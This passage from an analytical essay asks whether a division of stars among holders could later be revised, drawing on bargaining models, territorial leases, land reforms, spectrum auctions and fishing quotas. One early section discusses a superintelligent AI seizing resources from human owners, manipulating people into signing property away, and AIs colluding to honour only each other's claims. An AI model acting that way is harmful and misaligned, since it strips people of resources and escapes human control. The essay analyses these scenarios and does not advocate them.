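The people who govern a holder may also have reasons of their own to reject a revision. Powell considers a state with two factions, where the one in power keeps most of what the state has. Suppose it keeps 80% and the other faction gets 20%. The rulers have a 50% chance of staying in power if they accept a new division, and a 90% chance if they win a war. If the probability of winning is *p* = 0.8 and war destroys 10% of the resources, the rulers expect to get 53% of the original resources by fighting. They expect only 50% from peace even if their state gets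 everything, so they would reject any offer. A state that acted as a single decision-maker would accept 72%.

### Whether any claim would survive superintelligence

Simon Lermen, who attacks the idea of owning galaxies, argues that property always depends on force, either by the owner or by a state that protects the owner. The Aztecs had plenty of gold, but the Spanish had more military power and took it. In the model, a superintelligent AI facing human owners would have a *p* close to 1 and a *c* close to 0, so it would have no reason to accept less than everything. Lermen adds that even an AI that formally respected contracts could talk people into signing away what they own. If there were many AIs, they might recognise one another's property but no one else's.

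Whether an AI following its developers' rules would uphold ownership depends on who can change those rules. The defender who suggested it might thought a company's head would struggle to change them secretly, since staff, shareholders and governments would object. He compared such an attempt to a hospital director trying to get the hospital to poison patients the director dislikes. Others answered that Stalin gained control largely by appointing loyal people, and that a whole company might act against everyone outside it.

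Another participant imagined a small group that controls the AI and divides space among shareholders, because existing shareholdings are an obvious basis for agreement. A sceptic thought equal shares for the group's members would be more obvious. If so, a division might survive, but it would be among those in control and have little to do with today's shareholdings.

A further reply drew on evolutionary game theory. The biologist John Maynard Smith showed that animals can do better by respecting whoever reached a territory first than by always fighting or always giving way. Maps of tracked wolf packs show them keeping to sharp boundaries. But this convention benefits animals when a fight would harm both contestants more than the territory would help them, so wolves respect the boundaries of other packs but not those of deer.

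These replies make it plausible that property could survive among parties able to hurt one another, or under an AI that wants to protect it. They don't show that humans could defend their claims against a superintelligence that wants the resources for itself. If they couldn't, a division among human value systems would last only as long as the AI chose to uphold it, and so would any right to revise it.

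### Bargains without an outside enforcer

If no single party is that dominant, several things can help a bargain last. One is **a third party that always joins the victim of an attack**. Suppose A and B start with equal strength and half the resources each, and each would lose a tenth of the total by fighting, whoever wins. If each side's chance of winning is again proportional to its strength, A gains by attacking once it is more than 1.5 times as strong as B. If a third holder as strong as B always helps B, A has to become more than three times as strong as B. But A might win the third holder's support by offering it part of B's share, and an ally a thousand light-years away may arrive too late.

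**Repeated dealings** give each side something to lose by breaking its word. *How to make the future better* gives the example of the United States and China each pledging to limit how many power stations they build each year. Each country can watch the other and stop cooperating if the other cheats. Fearon points out that this fails if one betrayal can eliminate the victim, because nobody is left to retaliate. Repeated dealings should therefore work better for small, regular transfers than for a review at which one side could lose everything.

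Hostages give A more to lose by attacking. If A leaves something worth *h* where B can destroy it, the smallest share A will accept without attacking falls to *p* − *c* − *h*. With *p* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.05, an equal split survives only if *h* is at least 0.25, which is half of everything A holds. The best hostage is something A values and B doesn't, since B then gains nothing by seizing it without provocation. A rising power can also give away some of its new strength. Fearon interprets "compensation" this way, an old European practice in which states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make gains too.

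Deterrence also uses up resources, and Powell notes that a side may prefer a war now to paying for defences forever. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote that the indefinite cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or into some form of dictatorship. Suppose two evenly matched sides each hold half of the resources, and a war would destroy 40% of the total and permanently eliminate the loser. Each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 60%, so its expected share from war is 30% of the original total. War becomes the better choice if each side would otherwise have to spend more than 20% of the total, or 40% of its own half, on defence.

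Slow shifts in power are safer than sudden ones because the rising side, while still weak, has time to compensate the declining side. The more patient the sides are, the slower the shift has to be. In the earlier case, war destroys 10% and A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Suppose that rise is steady and A gives B everything in the meantime. If both sides value each year 5% less than the one before, B has no reason to attack as long as the rise takes at least five or six years. If they discount each year by only one part in a million, the rise has to take about 270,000 years. Even then, A ends up with at least 0.72 without a fight if it waits.

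## What happened to time-limited territorial leases

States have often let other states use or govern part of their land until a set date. In such a *territorial lease*, the owner (the lessor) keeps formal sovereignty, and the user (the lessee) gets some or all of the powers of a government there. A boundary can remain after the treaty that set it ends, but a lease can expire. This makes leases the closest parallel on Earth to a share of cosmic resources with an end date. The lessor corresponds to the authority behind the division, and the lessee to the holder of a share.

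Gal-Or and Strauss (2008), in *International Leases as a Legal Instrument of Conflict Resolution*, sort leases by how they end. A lease may run for a fixed term, renew automatically unless someone objects, last until a certain event, last until both sides agree to end it, or last forever. The stated duration doesn't reliably predict how long a lease will last. They note that the United States was granted the Panama Canal Zone in perpetuity but later gave it back.

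The table compares nine cases. The Suez Canal was run under a company's concession rather than a lease between states, but the concession also gave foreigners rights on Egyptian land until a set date.

| Territory | Term agreed | Stronger side | Payment | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Territories of Hong Kong (China to Britain, 1898) | 99 years | Britain at signing, China at the end | None | Britain left on time in 1997 and gave up the rest of Hong Kong too |
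| Suez Canal (Egypt to a French-led company) | 99 years from 1869 | The company's European backers, until the United States stopped them | A share of profits | Egypt nationalised it in 1956, 12 years early, and paid 28.3 million Egyptian pounds in compensation |
| Panama Canal Zone (Panama to the United States, 1903) | Forever | United States throughout | $10 million, then a yearly sum that began at $250,000 | Treaties of 1977 ended the zone in 1979 and American control of the canal in 1999 |
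| Porkkala (Finland to the Soviet Union, 1944) | 50 years | Soviet Union throughout | 5 million Finnish marks a year | The Soviet Union left in 1956, 38 years early |
| Guantánamo Bay (Cuba to the United States, 1903) | Since 1934, until both agree to end it or the United States leaves | United States throughout | About $4,000 a year, which Cuba refuses | The United States is still there |
| Philippine bases (Philippines to the United States, 1947) | 99 years, later shortened to end in 1991 | United States throughout | None at first, later large aid packages | The United States left in 1992 |
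| Baqura and Ghamr (Jordan to Israel, 1994) | 25 years, renewing unless one side gave notice | Israel throughout | None | Jordan gave notice, and Israel left in 2019 |
| Sevastopol (Ukraine to Russia, 1997) | 20 years, extended in 2010 to 2042 | Russia throughout | About $98 million a year in debt relief, then also cheaper gas | Russia annexed it in 2014 |
| Diego Garcia (Mauritius to Britain, 2025) | 99 years from entry into force | Britain, with the United States behind it | About £101 million a year on average | Not in force by late November 2026 |

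In most of these cases the lessee was the stronger side throughout, so they mainly test whether a strong lessee leaves when the lease expires. Hong Kong is the only case in which the balance of power clearly reversed during the lease.

### Why Britain gave back land it could have kept

China permanently ceded Hong Kong Island to Britain in 1842 and the tip of the Kowloon peninsula in 1860. The New Territories, which it leased to Britain in 1898, made up about nine-tenths of the colony's land. Under the treaties, Britain had to return only the leased part in 1997. But the city had spread across the boundary between the ceded and leased land. The airport and the container port stood on leased land, and much of the drinking water came from China. British officials concluded that the ceded land was not viable on its own, and in 1984 Britain agreed to return everything.

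China could also have used force. Margaret Thatcher recalled Deng Xiaoping telling her that he could take the whole place that afternoon. This had been true for decades, but China had left the colony alone, partly because it earned much of its foreign currency there. The lease's end date therefore wasn't what had kept China from acting sooner. It gave both governments a day to plan for, and it happened to fall when China was strong enough to insist on getting the land back.

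The lease's expiry date caused trouble long before it arrived. Hong Kong's banks often made 15-year loans, so by the early 1980s new mortgages on leased land would have run past the end of the lease. The governor raised the problem in Beijing in 1979, 18 years before the lease ended. Investors lost security of tenure, just as holders of stars would before a review.

In the 1984 agreement, China also promised to leave Hong Kong's way of life unchanged for 50 years, until 2047. In 2017 its foreign ministry called the agreement a historical document with no practical significance, and in 2020 China imposed a security law that Britain considers a breach of the agreement. Because China already controlled Hong Kong, Britain had no way to enforce the promise for the remaining years.

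### Rights that ended early

The Suez Canal Company offered Egypt money and a share of profits in return for a 40-year extension of its concession. Egypt's assembly refused in 1910, when the concession still had 58 years to run. British troops guarded the canal until June 1956, and Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company about six weeks after the last of them left.

Britain, France and Israel invaded that autumn. They were winning the fighting when the United States refused to support the falling pound, and Britain accepted a ceasefire within days of landing its troops. Egypt was much the weaker side militarily, but it kept the canal because a third party had power over its opponents. The canal's closure also hurt people outside the conflict. *Contracts, Cold War, and Foreign Policy* (Watson, 2026) examines the case of a ship carrying American wheat to Iran that had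 to go 3,000 miles out of its way. A US court refused to award extra payment for the detour.

Panama never became strong enough to expel the United States, but it could make staying unpleasant. More than 20 people died in riots over the Canal Zone in 1964. American military leaders supported the 1977 treaties to hand over the canal, partly because a canal is easy to sabotage and hard to guard in a hostile country. The treaties also let the United States keep what it needed most, which was passage for its ships and the right to defend the canal's neutrality indefinitely. Even so, the US Senate approved them with only one vote to spare. In his inaugural address in January 2025, Donald Trump said the United States would take the canal back, so the handover may not be final.

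The Soviet Union gave up its naval base at Porkkala early, although Finland could not have forced it to leave. The base was close enough to shell Helsinki, and the 1944 armistice gave the Soviet Union the land until 1994. But by the mid-1950s new weapons had made a coastal base there less useful, and the Soviet Union controlled the opposite shore of the gulf anyway. Giving up the base also strengthened its campaign against American bases abroad. In September 1955 it agreed to leave, and Finland extended a treaty of friendship with it for 20 years. By contrast, an earlier Soviet lease at Hanko, which Finland granted in 1940 for 30 years, ended in wartime. The two countries were at war again in 1941, and the Soviet garrison left that December.

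The United States leased military bases in the Philippines under a 1947 agreement that would have lasted until 2046, but in 1966 the two governments shortened it to end in 1991. A new Philippine constitution then required a two-thirds Senate vote for any extension. In September 1991, 11 senators voted for an extension and 12 against, short of even a majority. The Cold War was ending, and a volcanic eruption had just buried one of the two main bases in ash. The United States left the following year.

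### Lessees that stayed

Cuba's lease of Guantánamo Bay to the United States has no end date. A Cuban government under American influence signed it in 1903, and under a 1934 treaty it ends only if the United States consents or leaves. Michael Strauss, a specialist in territorial leases, explains in Exploring Geopolitics' *Introducing Michael Strauss* that the lease gave the United States "complete jurisdiction and control". Cuba's Supreme Court then ruled that Cuban law must treat the area as foreign. Since the 1959 revolution, Cuba has demanded the land back and, apart from one early cheque, has refused the rent.

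Cuba also tried to use the base's dependence on its surroundings by cutting off its water supply in 1964. The United States brought water in by ship and built a desalination plant, and the base has not needed Cuban water since.

Russia's lease on facilities in Sevastopol for its Black Sea Fleet was due to end in 2017. Strauss said in the interview, before the lease was extended, that Ukraine refused to renew it and that Russia seemed intent on staying. In 2010 a new Ukrainian president extended the lease by 25 years in return for a discount on gas, which Ukraine badly needed. In 2014, after protests had driven him out, Russia seized Crimea. It then cancelled the lease agreements and the discount, arguing that it no longer had anything to rent.

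Extending the lease did not protect Ukraine's ownership, and the base made it easier for Russia to seize Crimea because its troops were already there. A lessor that lets a stronger party establish itself on the territory gives that party the defender's position. According to Strauss, some scholars a century ago called territorial leases "disguised cessions" because sovereignty had sometimes passed to the lessee, though he stresses that this is far from the rule.

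### A lease that a third party is blocking

Britain separated the Chagos Islands from Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent, and removed the inhabitants to make room for an American base on the largest island, Diego Garcia. In 2019 the International Court of Justice advised that Britain should give the islands up, and the UN General Assembly agreed by 116 votes to 6. Britain signed a treaty in May 2025 that recognises Mauritius as sovereign over the islands and lets Britain keep running Diego Garcia for 99 years. Mauritius's prime minister, quoted in allAfrica's *Faute de ratification, Port-Louis pourrait saisir la justice*, describes the 99 years as an initial period.

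The United States first welcomed the treaty and then withdrew its support. allAfrica's *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* links the change to disputes with Britain over Greenland and over Britain's refusal to let the island be used for attacks on Iran. Britain halted the necessary legislation in April 2026, and in September its defence secretary accepted that the treaty could not proceed without American backing. The article also argues that Mauritius lost its leverage by repeatedly promising that the base could stay.

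The treaty was still not in force in late November 2026. On 4 November, the British and Mauritian prime ministers had agreed only to work on a shared plan by the end of the year (The Rio Times, *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan*, 2026). Mauritius's foreign minister said on 27 November that his government would choose another course if December passed without one (Asianet Newsable, *Mauritius Sets December Deadline for Chagos Archipelago Agreement Deal*, 2026). Mauritius may go to court again, but international courts have no police or army to carry out their rulings (allAfrica, *Quand le droit se heurte à la puissance*, 2026).

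The 99-year lease begins only when the treaty takes effect. Until then, Britain keeps the islands, and the date when the lease could end gets later.

### What separates the outcomes

Relative strength alone doesn't explain the outcomes in the table. The United States was far stronger than Panama, the Philippines and Cuba, but it left Panama and the Philippines and stayed in Cuba. Israel was much stronger than Jordan in 2018, when Jordan's king gave a year's notice that he would end the lease on two small areas that Israelis farmed. Israel handed them over on time. The lease was part of the peace treaty that secures Israel's longest border, and the land was worth little compared with the treaty.

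A rough model shows how the other factors combine. Suppose a territory is worth 100 to the lessee while its neighbours cooperate. If the lessee overstays, the neighbours cut the territory off, which destroys a fraction *d* of that value, and holding on costs the lessee a further *c*. Leaving brings it a benefit *b*, in money, goodwill or rights it can keep. The lessee leaves if

*b* > 100(1 − *d*) − *c*.

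When *c* is 5, a lessee that would lose 90% of the value by being cut off will leave if offered more than 5. A lessee that would lose only 10% will leave only if offered more than 85.

In Hong Kong, *d* was close to 1 and China could make *c* enormous, so Britain left in return for little more than promises. The desalination plant at Guantánamo reduced *d*. Panama raised *c*, and the treaties raised *b* by preserving American use of the canal. The value of the Porkkala base had fallen far below 100. Russia valued the port of Sevastopol for more than its military use, and expected to withstand other countries' response.

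Third parties have both ended and prolonged control of territory. The United States forced Britain and France out of Suez but has so far kept Britain in the Chagos Islands. In both cases, Britain gave way because it depended on the United States for something else.

### How far to trust these cases

Nine cases are too few for statistics, and most of them are famous because something dramatic happened. A fishing harbour lease that ended quietly on schedule would be much harder to find. Strauss's *Territorial Leasing in Diplomacy and International Law* covers a practice that its publisher calls relatively common but unexplored. No published dataset seems to compare the scheduled and actual end dates of leases.

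Looking at all the leases that one country granted at about the same time avoids picking only famous cases. In 1898 and 1899, China leased land to four European powers under five agreements. Japan took over Russia's 25-year lease at Port Arthur in 1905 and made China extend it to 99 years in 1915. In 1914, Japan captured Qingdao, which Germany held on a 99-year lease. France gave up its 99-year lease at Guangzhouwan in 1945, after a Japanese occupation. Britain was to hold Weihaiwei for as long as Russia held Port Arthur, but stayed for 25 years after Russia lost it. Britain's other lease, for the New Territories, was the only one of the five that ended when its text said it would.

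A weak state granted all five of these leases under pressure, and two world wars followed, so one in five probably understates how often leases in general end as agreed. The orderly handover of 1997 still appears to have been unusual.

The best systematic evidence concerns American bases. In *Access Granted*, Pettyjohn and Kavanagh (2016) recorded every peacetime case they could find between 1945 and 2014 in which a host country cut back American basing rights or charged more for them. They counted 17 evictions, 57 new restrictions and 38 increases in payment. On 18 occasions the United States paid more for fewer rights.

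Many early agreements heavily favoured the United States because other countries were weak after the Second World War. As those countries recovered, they demanded better terms, much as the bargaining model would predict. Keeping formal sovereignty helped them because it gave them a recognised right to reopen the terms. Cooley and Spruyt, in *Contracting States*, use the term "incomplete contracts" for agreements that deliberately leave matters open to later negotiation, and try to explain why some last and others collapse.

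The type of relationship mattered too. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh found that host countries that mainly wanted money were the most likely to restrict or end American access. The most reliable hosts were democracies whose leaders broadly agreed that American forces were good for their country.

This evidence is also limited because it covers only one lessee, which was by far the richest and had bases elsewhere. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh count agreements that a host let lapse together with those it cut short, so the 17 evictions don't show how often end dates held. Two other datasets measure different things. *The Sound of Silence*, a dissertation on secrecy in base negotiations, covers 59 agreements from 1939 to 1971, and Kane counts American troops by country since 1950.

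Leases meant to settle disputes over sovereignty have the most encouraging record. Strauss knows of six, and all of them settled the dispute. Under the oldest, France has paid Spain an annual rent since 1856 for rights in a patch of the Pyrenees. But all six concern very small areas with few if any inhabitants and few natural resources, and the disputes were calm when the parties negotiated. A settled star with billions of years of fuel has almost none of these features.

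### Leases between stars

A settled star system would usually lack the condition that mattered most in Hong Kong, which was dependence on its neighbours. The system has its own energy and raw materials, and its nearest neighbour is light-years away. If the neighbours stopped trading with it, it would stop receiving their designs and discoveries, but its machines would keep running, so *d* in the model is close to zero. If stars are as easy to defend as MacAskill and Millidge think, *c* is also small once the defences are in place. With *d* at 0 and *c* at 1, the authority would have to offer the holder more than 99% of what the star is worth.

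Dependence is more plausible inside one planetary system. Holders who share the Sun might rely on power that someone else beams to them, on a common launcher, or on an agreement about orbits that keeps them from blocking each other's light. A lease on part of a swarm of solar collectors could work somewhat like the one on the New Territories, provided it ended before the holder could supply itself.

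The founders could also create dependence on purpose, for instance by withholding a component that a settlement needs and cannot make. The desalination plant at Guantánamo suggests that such dependence might not last long. A holder with the resources of a star and several centuries to work could probably find a substitute for almost anything.

The pressure that Panama applied has no obvious counterpart for a leased star. The Canal Zone ran through the middle of a country whose people wanted it back, while a star has no neighbouring population to protest. Opposition would have to come from the star's own inhabitants or from within the holder's government. American and Philippine senators decided the future of bases that no foreign army was threatening. A holder whose members think that agreements should be honoured might likewise leave on time, but only if those values last as long as the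 lease.

Third parties would have less influence too. The United States could stop Britain in 1956 because the pound was losing value day by day. Between distant stars, such pressure would come centuries or millennia too late. Neighbours within a few light-years could react sooner, but they might also have little that the holder needs.

Most lessees in the table also had somewhere to go back to. The Soviet garrison at Porkkala returned to the much larger Soviet Union, and when British officials left Hong Kong, more than six million residents stayed under a new government. A holder whose members all live at its only star would lose its home by returning it, while a holder with a thousand stars would lose little by returning one. The founders would have a better chance of getting stars back if every holder had some on permanent terms and others on lease, and if the leased stars were the ones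 it needed least.

A lease may be easier to end if the holder can keep the use it cares about. The United States gave up the Panama Canal but kept the right to send ships through it. A holder that wants a star mainly for a long calculation could hand over the star and keep a claim to part of the computing time. This works only if the holder trusts the next owner to honour the claim, and Britain's experience with Hong Kong since 1997 is a reason to doubt that the owner would.

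No territorial lease on Earth has lasted thousands of years, so there is no direct precedent for one that long. Even during the 99-year lease of the New Territories, China's government changed completely. An emperor's government signed the lease, a republic replaced it in 1912, and the communist government that took back the land in 1997 had always denied that the lease was valid. All three claimed to represent China, and Britain knew which of them to hand the territory to. When a lease between stars ends after 10,000 years, several parties might claim to be the lessor, and a holder that wanted to stay could say it was waiting for them to settle the dispute.

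## Taking back entrenched rights: land, spectrum and permits

Unlike a lease, most property has no end date. Even a permit that a government could cancel at any time tends to get harder to cancel every year, because its holders build things that depend on it, buyers pay for it, and banks accept it as security for loans. Many people therefore have a lot to lose by the time anyone proposes a reform.

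### Why later holders lose from a reform

In *The Transitional Gains Trap*, the economist Gordon Tullock (1975) asked why so many government programmes meant to help an industry seem to leave it no better off than any other. His best-known example is the taxi permit, called a medallion in New York.

Suppose a city gives away 10,000 taxi permits and then stops issuing them. As demand grows, each cab earns $50,000 a year more than the driver and the car could earn doing anything else. If investors expect a return of 5%, a permit sells for

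$50,000 / 0.05 = $1 million.

The first owner paid nothing for the permit and gains the whole million by selling it. The next owner borrows a million to buy it, pays $50,000 a year in interest, and ends up earning no more than in any other job. If the city then lets anyone drive a taxi, the second owner loses the extra $50,000 a year but still owes the million. The first owner, who got all the benefit, may have retired long ago.

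Suppose the shortage costs passengers $60,000 a year per cab, of which $50,000 goes to the owner in higher fares and $10,000 is the value of trips they no longer take. Ending the shortage would be worth $1.2 million per cab to them, but compensating the owner would use up $1 million of that. Each passenger also has less reason to fight for the reform than an owner has to fight against it. If there are five million passengers, each loses $120 a year from the shortage, while an owner would lose $50,000 a year from the reform.

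Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, concludes that the harm from restrictive licensing is usually irreversible, so governments should consider carefully before introducing it. In New York, one taxi medallion sold for $1.26 million, and the Manhattan Institute calculates that prices rose by over 2,700% between 1975 and 2013. The city never abolished medallions, but Uber and similar companies began carrying passengers without them. Living Economics describes a near collapse of the medallion market, in which lenders foreclosed on drivers who owed more than their medallions were worth. In 2021 the city agreed to guarantee reduced loans for the drivers.

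Nobody could bypass the holder of a star in this way, because a star's energy is useful under any law. A taxi medallion was valuable only because the law kept other cabs off the road.

A provisional division might still avoid part of the trap, because buyers pay less for something they may lose. If there is a 5% chance each year that the city will abolish permits without compensation, a permit is worth only about $500,000. Its owner earns 10% a year for as long as it lasts, and half of that is payment for taking the risk. But after a few centuries without a revision, buyers might stop believing in the risk, and the price would climb back towards $1 million. If shares were inalienable, as the LessWrong critic of *AI 2040* proposes, no later holder would have bought one, though holders would still have built things on their shares.

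### Land reforms that worked quickly

After the Second World War, three governments in East Asia took farmland from landlords and sold it to the tenants who worked it.

| Country and main law | What a landlord could keep | Payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1946 | About one hectare of rented land (four in Hokkaido), or none if the landlord lived elsewhere | Cash and bonds, at prices fixed in 1945 | Rented land fell from 46% of farmland to about 10% |
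| South Korea, 1949, amended in 1950 | Up to three hectares that the family farmed itself | Bonds worth one and a half years' main crop | Rented land fell from about 65% of farmland to about 8% |
| Taiwan, 1953 | About three hectares of average rice land | Two and a half years' main crop, 70% in bonds payable in crops and 30% in shares of state companies | About 140,000 hectares went to nearly 195,000 families |

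In Japan and South Korea, inflation wiped out most of the value of what landlords were paid for their land. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that the price had been fair, but the landlords stayed organised, and in 1965 parliament approved a further payment to them. Taiwan's bonds kept their value better because the government repaid them in rice and sweet potatoes.

In each country, the people who imposed the reform owed little to the landlords. In Japan, an American occupation pushed it through. Taiwan's Nationalist government had just arrived from mainland China, where its supporters could no longer reach their own land. In South Korea, American administrators sold land that Japanese owners had left behind. The new South Korean government also had to compete with North Korea, which had already given land to its peasants. Officials in all three countries had good land registers showing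 who owned each field.

The new owners had been farming the same fields as tenants, so production could continue. The reform mostly changed who collected the rent. For a settled star, the closest equivalent would be to leave the inhabitants and their machines in place and reassign only the surplus output.

### Slow purchase and sudden seizure

South Africa's first democratic government set out in 1994 to transfer 30% of white-owned farmland within five years, mainly by buying it from willing sellers. Landowners could refuse to sell or ask for a high price, and land reform always received less than 1% of the national budget. By the late 2010s the state's programmes had transferred less than 10% of white-owned farmland. Estimates that also count private purchases by black farmers are considerably higher. Since the mid-2000s the state has kept much of the land it buys and leased it to farmers.

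South African President Cyril Ramaphosa signed a new Expropriation Act in January 2025. CMS's *The Expropriation Act 13 of 2024* (2025) explains that the law allows expropriation for a public purpose or in the public interest, normally for "just and equitable" compensation. In some cases paying nothing may be just, such as when land is unused and its owner is mainly waiting for its price to rise. Under this test, a holder saving a star for later use would look much like that owner.

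No land has yet been transferred under the Act. Moonstone's *SCA's property rights ruling has lessons for new expropriation law* reports that more than a year after the Act was signed, the president had not issued the proclamation that would bring it into operation. Briefly's *AfriForum Heads to Court to Challenge Expropriation Act* (2026) describes a civil rights group's constitutional challenge, with three days of hearings in March 2026 just to decide who could take part.

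For ten years after independence in 1980, Zimbabwe's constitution largely restricted the government to buying farms from willing sellers. From 2000, war veterans and supporters of the ruling party occupied white-owned farms, and the government then seized most of the roughly 4,500 large commercial farms without paying for the land. Well over 100,000 families received plots, but many farmworkers lost their jobs and homes. Tobacco sales fell from about 237 million kilograms in 2000 to 48 million in 2008, during a wider economic collapse. Sales set a new record in 2018, by which time small farmers grew much of the crop.

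The new farmers mostly held permits or leases that banks would not accept as security, so they struggled to borrow for seed and equipment. In 2020 the government agreed to pay the former owners $3.5 billion for buildings, wells and other improvements, though not for the land itself. It began paying in 2025, mostly in bonds.

The political scientist Michael Albertus compared land reforms around the world in *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015) and found that dictatorships had redistributed more land than democracies. Rulers tended to make large transfers when they had split from the landowning elite and no court or legislature could easily stop them. Democracies more often bought land at market prices, as South Africa did. His comparison covers many countries, so it is better evidence than a few famous reforms, but the governments that seized land differed from the others in many ways besides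 their constitutions.

His later book, *Property without Rights* (2021), found that governments that redistributed land usually withheld full ownership from the recipients, which kept them dependent on the state. An authority powerful enough to correct a division could likewise use the correction to control the new holders.

### How the United States bought back television channels

Radio spectrum is the range of frequencies that carries broadcasts and phone calls. By the 2010s, American phone companies wanted frequencies that television stations were using. More than 2,000 stations held licences, and a phone network needs a wide band free of broadcasting across whole regions.

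Buying out every station in such a band would have given each owner a veto. If each of eight owners in one city has a 90% chance of accepting a reasonable offer, the chance that all eight accept is 43%. For a hundred owners, it is about one in 38,000. An owner who knows the whole deal depends on their signature will also ask for far more than the station is worth.

Ausubel, Aperjis and Baranov (2017), in *Market Design and the FCC Incentive Auction*, explain how the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) got around this. Policymakers had rejected both compulsory purchase and letting the stations' ten-year licences expire. But they were willing to make a station change channels, as long as it reached the same viewers and somebody paid for the move. If a station on channel 48 refused to sell, the FCC could move it to channel 24, provided the station there sold instead. The FCC no longer needed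 particular stations to sell, so the stations had to compete with each other.

Bidding began in March 2016. The FCC made each station an opening offer, which could be as high as $900 million (FCC 2015), and lowered the offers round by round. A station could accept the latest offer or drop out and stay on the air. After each round, software checked whether each remaining bidder could still fit on the air alongside the stations that had dropped out. When a bidder no longer fit, its price stopped falling and it became a provisional winner.

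Phone companies and other buyers then bid against one another for the frequencies this would free. If their bids didn't cover the cost of clearing the channels, the FCC aimed to clear fewer and resumed both auctions. The bids covered the cost on the fourth attempt.

| Stage | Spectrum to clear | Stations' price | Buyers' bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 MHz | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 2 | 114 MHz | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
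| 3 | 108 MHz | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 4 | 84 MHz | $10.1 billion | $19.6 billion |

The last reduction in the number of channels to be cleared saved $30 billion while the bids hardly changed, because the final few channels were extremely expensive to clear. With this small reduction, the bids went from falling short of the cost to covering it almost twice over.

Final bids totaled $19.8 billion, according to the FCC's *Incentive Auction Closing and Channel Reassignment Public Notice* (2017). Stations received $10.05 billion, up to $1.75 billion was for moving costs, and at least $7.3 billion went to reducing the federal deficit. FCC figures reprinted by Cablefax list 175 winning stations and a largest payout of $304 million. Thirty of the winners only moved to a less desirable band. TelecomTV's *FCC announces results of world's first broadcast incentive auction* reported that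 another 957 stations had sold nothing but still had to change channels.

The FCC (2021) reported that stations had vacated 987 channels and cleared the whole band within the planned 39 months. Congress had raised the fund for these moves to $2.75 billion, and in August 2026 the FCC returned $881 million of it unused. The moves therefore cost at most about $1.9 billion, or a tenth of what the buyers bid.

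Ausubel and his co-authors helped design or run the auction, so their praise for it is not independent. They also acknowledge that the design allowed a company owning several stations to withhold some to raise the price of the others. A holder of many stars could do the same.

Small low-power stations fared worse. Their licences were *secondary*, so they had to make way for full-power stations and phone networks. The FCC let them stay until a phone company was ready to use the frequency. At first it didn't cover their moving costs, though Congress later provided some money for them. A division of the stars could also include secondary rights, letting someone use a region until its intended holder arrived. The low-power stations' experience suggests keeping such users from building anything they couldn't bear to lose.

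### Clearing the same band twice

The FCC has since applied a similar method to the C-band, which satellite companies use to send programmes to television and radio stations. In 2020 it ordered them to leave 300 of their 500 megahertz in the mainland United States, with 280 going to phone companies and 20 serving as a buffer. In July 2026 it decided to clear most of the remaining 200. The FCC (2026) plans to auction 160 megahertz, including the old buffer, by July 2027. The satellite companies will keep at most 60.

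The winning bidders will cover the costs of moving and pay the satellite companies extra to cooperate. SatNews' *FCC Approves Upper C-Band Order, Allocating $5.6 Billion to SES* (2026) puts the payments at $5.6 billion for SES and $504 million for Eutelsat. In return, the companies must launch new satellites and refit thousands of ground stations, according to Via Satellite's *FCC Approves a New C-Band Auction* (2026). Phone companies can start using the frequencies in the 75 largest markets in December 2030 and elsewhere in July 2031.

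According to the FCC's *Upper C-band (3.98–4.2 GHz)* (2026), phone companies in the 2020 round had to make all the required payments before they could switch on their networks. Satellite companies therefore didn't have to rely on promises from phone companies that had already taken over their frequencies.

Spectrum is unusually easy to take back because using it doesn't deplete it. When one user stops transmitting, the next can use the whole frequency. Starlight is similar, because collecting it now doesn't reduce how much the star emits later, but a star's stored fuel can be used up.

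### Old power plants that stayed open

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set strict federal emission limits for new power plants but not for existing ones. Exempting existing holders from a new rule is called *grandfathering*. Amendments in 1977 required an old plant to meet modern standards only if its owner made a major change that increased pollution. Congress expected the old plants to wear out and close.

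The exemption made the old plants more valuable, because a new competitor had to buy expensive equipment that they didn't need. Owners kept them running by replacing worn parts, and argued in court over whether this was routine maintenance or a major change. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that fossil-fuel generating units that had started up in 1978 or earlier produced 45% of the electricity from fossil fuels in 2010 but 75% of the sulphur dioxide. Many of these units closed only in the following decade, after natural gas became cheap and the government issued a mercury rule that covered both old and new plants.

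A settlement that repairs itself would pose an extreme version of the same problem. If an authority exempted existing machines from a new rule until they wore out, the holder could keep the exemption forever by replacing one part at a time.

Congress did better with a 1990 programme that capped sulphur dioxide emissions and included the old plants. It gave their owners tradable allowances, mostly for free and based on past fuel use. Under the law, an allowance was not a property right, and the government could limit or end it. Allowances sold for more than $1,000 a ton at their peak in 2005. Within about seven years, stricter rules had made them nearly worthless, and owners received no compensation. By then emissions had fallen far below the cap.

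### From tonnes of fish to shares of the catch

New Zealand had to revise fishing rights only a few years after creating them. According to Sissenwine's *ITQs in New Zealand*, the government introduced tradable quotas in October 1986. It bought back some rights for NZ$42.4 million, cut others in proportion, and gave each remaining holder the right to catch a fixed tonnage every year forever. If fish became scarce, the government would buy quota back at the market price.

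In the first buyback, fishers sold for less than full value because no quota market existed yet, according to the UN Atlas of the Oceans' *The evolution of fisheries management in New Zealand*. A 1983 law had already removed part-time fishers without compensation, which *Allocation, Trade and Holding of Quota* says saved the government money but caused those fishers significant losses.

Then scientists found that some stocks, notably the slow-growing orange roughy, could support much smaller catches than expected. Suppose the total quota for a fish is 10,000 tonnes and the safe catch turns out to be 6,000. If holders own fixed tonnages, the government has to buy back 4,000 tonnes, which costs $20 million at $5,000 a tonne. If they own percentages, the government announces a new total, and someone with 1% may catch 60 tonnes instead of 100.

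In April 1990 the government converted the fixed tonnages into shares of an annual total. This shifted the risk of future cuts from taxpayers to holders. To soften the change, the government compensated holders for a few years out of the fees they paid.

The change made it easy to correct a mistake about the number of fish, but someone with a 1% share before a cut still had 1% afterwards. Shares in a cosmic division would work the same way. If a region turned out to contain less usable energy than the founders thought, everyone's allowance could shrink in proportion, but a holder with the wrong values would keep its percentage.

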